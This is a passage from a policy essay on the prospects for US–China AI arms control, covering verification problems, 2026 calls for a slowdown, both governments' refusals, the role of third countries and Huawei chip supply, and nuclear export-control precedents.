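Other differences are harder to overcome. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists a clear line between allowed and forbidden uses as one condition for successful arms control. A missile launcher is easy to classify, but the same Ascend chips can run a shopping assistant or train a hacking model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is a general-purpose technology. Limits on AI would therefore affect hospitals and banks as well as armies. Private companies also own most of what inspectors would need to see.

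A small violation may also matter more with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. Each superpower had thousands of warheads, so hiding a few dozen missiles would not have protected it from retaliation. If AI systems can speed up AI research enough, a few months of secret work might produce a lasting lead. Nobody knows whether they can, and a government's view of the risk will depend heavily on whether it believes they can.

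### Who has asked for a slower pace

The strongest calls for a coordinated slowdown in 2026 came from American companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between developers and more international cooperation, so that safety work could keep up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the broader call, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. A late-2025 statement cited by Scher and colleagues went further. Tens of thousands of people, including researchers, signed its call for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely.

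Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten its export controls. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his proposal a "Cold War playbook". He might reply that a lead gives American companies room to slow down. But together, the two requests look to Beijing like asking China to slow down while staying behind.

Both governments refused. China's Foreign Ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. Senior executives at Chinese AI companies have generally not asked for a slower pace either, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Trump called the warnings a "hoax", and later in September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year (CBS News). Epoch AI's estimate that the best open models, most of them Chinese, trail the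 best closed ones by about four months suggests a smaller lead. Trump's belief may matter more than the actual lead, since a country that thinks it is a year ahead will think it has more to lose from a pause.

The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* says companies and countries face the same problem. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but none wants to do so alone. It predicts cooperation on incidents rather than limits on what models can do.

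Most other analysts also expect modest measures. Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times), although he thought Trump was more willing to allow talks because he was confident in the American lead. McGuire said relations might not allow much more than the limited results of the September summit, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up (VOA). Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the leaders did not need a formal agreement and could create political space just by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

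These forecasts describe present politics, which can change quickly, as they did when Mythos appeared.

### Third countries

An agreement between the United States and China would soon involve other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the two countries stopped, developers elsewhere would catch up within a couple of years. They propose offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions on those that refuse.

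Two competing suppliers could undermine such pressure. If a Gulf state rejected inspections and the United States refused to sell it chips, it could ask Huawei instead, and it would not need many. At the speed DeepSeek's researchers found for the Ascend 910C, nine of Huawei's 384-chip super-nodes would roughly match the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3, and that training run exceeded the lowest proposed treaty cap. Their 3,456 chips would be about 0.2 per cent of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

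For now, few countries have this choice at a large scale. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence of a large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated. In a simulation in *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems analyse policy, uncommitted countries joined the Western side. AI agents playing governments and companies formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both Americans and Chinese. When the rules required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions did, and their proposals included exchanging computing power for safety commitments. AI agents acting out documented positions are weak evidence of what real governments would do, especially if Ascend chips become plentiful.

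If Washington and Beijing cooperated, having only two main suppliers would become an advantage. They could agree to sell large quantities of chips only to countries that accept inspections, and a country that refused would have no other major supplier. Nuclear exports offer a precedent. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts exports that could help other countries build nuclear weapons, while still competing in almost every other area.

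Scher and Thiergart think shared export controls would be hard to protect against a country that joins and later decides to break them. If Huawei had spare chips and a willing buyer, Beijing would have to block the sale and trust that Nvidia was turning down similar ones.
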